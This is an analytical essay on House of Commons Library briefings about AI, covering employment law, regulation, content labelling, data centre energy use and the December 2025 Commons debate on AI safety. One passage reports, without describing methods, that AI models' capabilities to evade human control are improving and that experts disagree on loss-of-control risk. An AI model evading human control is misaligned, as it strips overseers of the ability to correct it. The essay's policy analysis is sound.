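The August 2023 briefing on AI and employment law covered employers' use of software to help manage people. This "algorithmic management" has spread across many sectors, according to what appears to be a copy of the Library's own summary from the youth employment charity Movement to Work. The Library identified three broad uses. The first is recruitment, where employers use AI to write job adverts, find candidates and filter CVs, and may use chatbots to guide people through an application, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Artificial intelligence and employment law* (2023). The second is assigning tasks and assessing performance, and the third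 is monitoring staff. SMB's *Artificial intelligence and employment law*, an article from a London law firm, adds that these tools are more common in large companies, especially in professional and technical industries.

Most of the law that applies is much older than the tools. Trowers & Hamlins' *Artificial intelligence and connected tech* identifies three parts of it. Under the common law, employers and workers owe each other a duty of mutual trust and confidence, so an employer needs to be able to explain its decisions. The Equality Act 2010 matters because an AI tool may be biased. The Employment Rights Act 1996 applies when AI has played a part in a dismissal. If a manager sacks a driver because a program gave the driver a low score, and cannot explain how the program arrived at that score, it will be hard to persuade a tribunal that the dismissal was fair. The Library proposed no changes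 to the law, as SMB points out, but reported the differing views of political and social interest groups.

The April 2025 briefing covered the government's use of AI in its departments. Ministers are both the main source of information on this subject and the people MPs are supposed to scrutinise.

Jack Clift's briefing of January 2026 covers AI content labelling, the marking of text, images, audio or video to show that AI made or altered it. The Library describes the briefing as an overview of what labelling is, why people use it and how it works. According to Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU*, the briefing surveys labelling techniques, their limitations and what companies have started to do, and highlights the benefits of a standard approach. The briefing's main legal point is that no UK law specifically requires anyone to label AI-generated content.

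### Regulation and safety

The March 2026 version of Elizabeth Rough's briefing on AI regulation makes a similar but broader legal finding, that the UK has no law covering AI as a technology. Regulators deal with AI in the context where people use it, under rules that mostly apply to humans and machines alike. Some regulators have a wider role. Rough's example is the Information Commissioner's Office, which publishes guidance on AI and data protection and on explaining decisions made with AI.

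The briefing introduces the technology and then covers the policies of the Conservative governments of 2021 to 2024, Labour's approach to regulation, Labour's wider AI policy, outside commentary, and European laws and treaties. A long reading list follows. This order suits an MP who is new to the subject, because the present government's position is hard to understand without knowing the 2023 white paper that came before it.

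The House of Commons Library describes its separate briefing on AI safety as an introduction to "possible AI risks and harms" and to how governments and others manage them. Rough defines the aim of AI safety as making sure that AI systems benefit humans and do not harm them. This definition is broad enough to include both a biased recruitment tool and a system that escapes human control.

Splitting the subject between two papers keeps each one manageable, but an MP who reads only the paper on regulation will learn who regulates AI today and much less about whether its dangers call for stronger rules.

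### How the definitions changed

In 2023 the Commons Library divided AI into two kinds. Narrow AI performs one specific task, such as recognising speech, and cannot adapt to another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also known as strong AI, would be able to learn and reason. The House of Lords Library used these definitions to prepare peers for a debate on 24 July that year, and noted that they drew on research from Stanford University and other sources. The definitions cannot have come from the employment law briefing, which the Commons Library published more than two weeks later. The debate pack of June 2023 is a more likely source. The employment law briefing also used the distinction, and Mondaq describes its "general AI" as applicable across any discipline.

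By March 2026 Rough's summary had three categories. Narrow AI had almost the same definition as before. Generative AI creates new content, such as text and images, by learning statistical patterns in data. Agentic AI goes further by making decisions and acting on its own.

ChatGPT fitted neither of the older categories well. It could write a poem and correct a computer program, so it hardly matched a definition of AI that performs one task, but few people would have called it AGI in 2023. The newer categories describe products that MPs and their constituents use. They overlap, since developers usually build agents on top of generative models. They also sort systems by what they do rather than how capable they are, so a weak agent and a very powerful one get the same label.

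This makes the new scheme less useful for arguments about losing control of AI. Those concerns are mostly about systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the 2023 definition of AGI at least provided a term for them. In the December 2025 debate on AI safety, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley mixed the two schemes, contrasting today's generative systems with a "potential future of general AI".

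The Library also dropped its reassuring remark from 2023 that narrow AI systems are often tools meant to assist people's work, not replace it. Rough's summary defines narrow AI without commenting on jobs. That seems an improvement, because whether a tool is used to help staff or replace them depends largely on the employer.

### How the papers present disagreement

Judging by the contents page, Rough gives more space to government policy than to outside commentary. The policies of the two governments run from page 11 to page 21. Outside commentary on regulation starts on page 21 and the section on Europe starts on page 22, so critics and supporters share little more than a page. Rough lists more commentary under further reading, from page 26.

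The imbalance arises partly because a government produces strategies, consultations and bills for a briefing to describe, while a critic may have made only one point in one report. But an MP with half an hour to read will still get ten pages on what ministers have done and perhaps one on why others think it inadequate or excessive.

The Library handles uncertain evidence at greater length in *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025), an August 2025 briefing that considers how much electricity the industry will need as AI spreads. It first cites International Energy Agency forecasts, which range from 2% to 4.4% of global electricity demand in 2030. It then discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained a language model in early 2025 with a fraction of the resources its American competitors needed. Some commentators thought this meant AI would need less energy than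 feared. Others replied that cheaper AI would encourage people to use more of it, and some experts warned that DeepSeek's approach used more energy when answering questions.

Clark and colleagues also cited a review of earlier forecasts, which found that widely reported studies had tended to overestimate the energy use of data centres and that lower estimates had proved more accurate. According to the review, though, AI might cause a sharp rise this time. Forecasters' past records help a non-specialist MP choose between the three opinions, so citing the review answers part of Sun's complaint about competing quotations.

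The choice of sources is easier to criticise. The briefings often cite techUK, which represents technology companies, on subjects where those companies have money at stake, such as energy prices and the resilience of data centres. They attribute claims to techUK by name, but readers still have to remember whom it represents. The briefings also cite bodies less friendly to the industry, such as the Environment Agency, which criticised the lack of data on how much water data centres use.

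Loss of control is a harder subject because the worst outcome has not happened, so there is no data on how often it occurs. One approach, used by the House of Lords Library, is to present the evidence and the unknowns before expert opinion. The Library first cites the government's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that some of the capabilities an AI model would need to evade human control were improving. It then says it is not known how fast those capabilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. Next, it reports that experts disagree about when, "if ever", loss of control will become a significant risk. It adds that the consequences would depend on the system's powers and objectives, and that some experts see a threat to human existence if an AI controlled weapons or financial systems.

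This order helps the reader see that the experts disagree because of specific gaps in the evidence. However, "some experts" could mean a handful of people or most of the field, and an MP deciding how seriously to take the risk would want to know which.

### The AI safety debate of 10 December 2025

AI safety was one of five debates in Westminster Hall that day (Hansard, 2025). The Library's pack is dated the day before. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate and thanked several people for helping him prepare, including Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He encouraged all MPs to read the briefing that PauseAI had sent them.

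Mohamed limited the subject to AI that might injure or kill people directly, for example as a weapon, in a cyber-attack or biological attack, or by escaping human control. This definition is narrower than Rough's. He began with the benefits of AI, such as faster analysis of hospital scans and working out the shapes of proteins. On loss of control, he quoted three eminent scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and industry leaders called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. He did not quote any scientist who thinks the danger is remote, though an MP making a case is not obliged to.

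Some of the disagreement came from other speakers. Wrigley doubted that Parliament could regulate a technology at all, and wanted rules for how people use it. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, called for a global ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. Many of the MPs talked about other subjects, including scams, copyright, sign language and chatbots that give children dangerous advice.

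A debate pack prepares an MP for this variety. It should help a speaker see what the minister is likely to say and what other parties think, and find the original documents. However, it may leave a busy MP with plenty of material and no argument to make. A campaign briefing starts from an argument and usually ends with a request to put to the minister. But campaigners have no duty to include the best objection to their case, such as Spencer's point about hostile states, so an MP who relies on them may first hear it from an opponent.

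Campaigners can also give one subject far more time than the Library can. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, describes her briefings of more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs. She also held eight meetings with only parliamentary staff. In August 2025, the UK branch of PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on safety testing. At the December debate, the Labour MP Sarah Russell noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery.

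Mohamed also relied on the Library, telling MPs in the same speech that a Library briefing had "found" that UK data centres use 2.5% of the country's electricity, and that this consumption was expected to rise fourfold by 2030. Clark and colleagues give both figures in their summary, but the Library had not measured electricity use itself. In the body of the paper they call the 2.5% an estimate and cite a House of Lords debate of 27 January 2025.

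The number was still reasonable. *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020* (Shah, 2026), an official statistics release published six months after the debate, estimates from meter readings that data centres took 4.5 terawatt hours from the grid in 2024, or 2% of the total. Including data centres that organisations run for their own use would raise that figure. The National Energy System Operator, which plans and balances the electricity system, used a different method and estimated 7.6 terawatt hours for 2023, or about 3%.

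The fourfold rise is less certain. It comes from the same operator's forecast of an increase from 5 to 22 terawatt hours by 2030, which would need growth of about 28% a year. Shah found growth of 41% over the four years to 2024, or about 9% a year. AI could speed up growth, but Clark and colleagues included a passage on the uncertainty of such forecasts. No one in the debate mentioned this passage or their point that data centres support nearly everything people do online. Mohamed used the figures to show AI's energy demands, but AI accounts for only part of the total.

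The briefing he cited may now contain different numbers. The House of Commons Library had a data centres briefing near the top of its Technology list in December 2026, most likely a revised version of the same one.

No speaker mentioned the debate pack, but some may have read it, since MPs can use a fact or question from a pack without citing it. The Library also answers enquiries in confidence, so any private help it gave Mohamed or another MP would appear in the transcript only if the MP mentioned it. Mohamed's thanks to PauseAI are evidence that the group helped him, but they don't show which passages it suggested or whether he would have said much the same without it. A transcript is therefore likely to make campaigners look more influential than the Library, whether or not they are.

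The MPs' main demand, an AI bill, could have come from several sources. At least four speakers, including Mohamed, called for one. The day before, a campaign for legislation on the most advanced AI had announced the support of more than 100 lawmakers (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). But Labour had also promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its manifesto, as Spencer reminded the minister, so MPs could easily have called for a bill without the campaign or a Library briefing.

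The minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not give them a date. He said the government believed in regulating the vast majority of AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 advanced models. The House then agreed to a non-binding motion that it had "considered AI safety".

### Use and misuse outside the Commons

Law firms also read the Library's AI papers. In 2023, Wiggin told clients that the briefings give a useful insight into the material "likely to be at MPs' fingertips" when they consider new laws. The Library warns that it writes its briefings to support MPs and that they are not legal advice, but a lawyer can use one as a well-referenced introduction and check the law elsewhere.

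The data centres briefing appears to have been used in a planning dispute. Slough Borough Council's website holds a copy labelled "CD 12.06", and planning inquiries commonly number their core documents this way. The subject matters in Slough, where Shah estimates that data centres used 65% of grid electricity in 2024.

Some of the firms are careless about who wrote the papers. Global Workplace Insider and SMB both credit the employment law briefing to the House of Commons. This is loosely accurate, since the Library is part of the House, but it could suggest that MPs had debated and approved the text. SMB also presents the briefing as a follow-up to the government's white paper, as if it were the next stage of the same policy.

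The law firm RPC made a worse mistake with the labelling paper. The headline of its article, *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026), attributes the paper to the government, although the text correctly credits the House of Commons Library. The Library works for MPs, including those who oppose the government, not for ministers. Clift's paper therefore does not state government policy, and the views it reports are not the Library's own.

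The distinction matters to RPC's clients. If a government department publishes a paper on labelling, a company may reasonably suspect that rules are coming, whereas a Library paper means only that MPs might want to know about the subject. RPC told readers that the briefing and a related government note showed "a clear policy direction" towards transparency and technical records of where content comes from, closely aligned with EU law. A large online platform might start spending money because of that statement.

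The government had been much less definite. On 19 March 2026, 11 days before RPC's article, Narayan said in a written answer that the government was still exploring whether technical solutions for labelling were feasible, according to Parallel Parliament. Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026) reported that ministers planned to consider requiring labels, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wanted to take time to "get this right".

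Not every firm made the same error. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) listed the paper as a House of Commons Library report, and Reed Smith told readers that it created no binding obligations. RPC itself named the Library correctly in another article. RPC's *Part 1*, a guide to UK regulators, predicts that Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, will be "alive" to a Library briefing in its thinking. Ofcom may well read the briefing but has no duty to follow it.

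MPs were still trying to persuade the government to make labels compulsory in June 2026, when they tabled an early day motion, a formal statement that members can sign to show support but that the House rarely debates. It describes mandatory labelling as straightforward and technically feasible, and 31 MPs have signed it, according to UK Parliament's *AI content labelling* (2026). The motion has the same title as Clift's briefing but opens with a survey by the accountancy firm KPMG.
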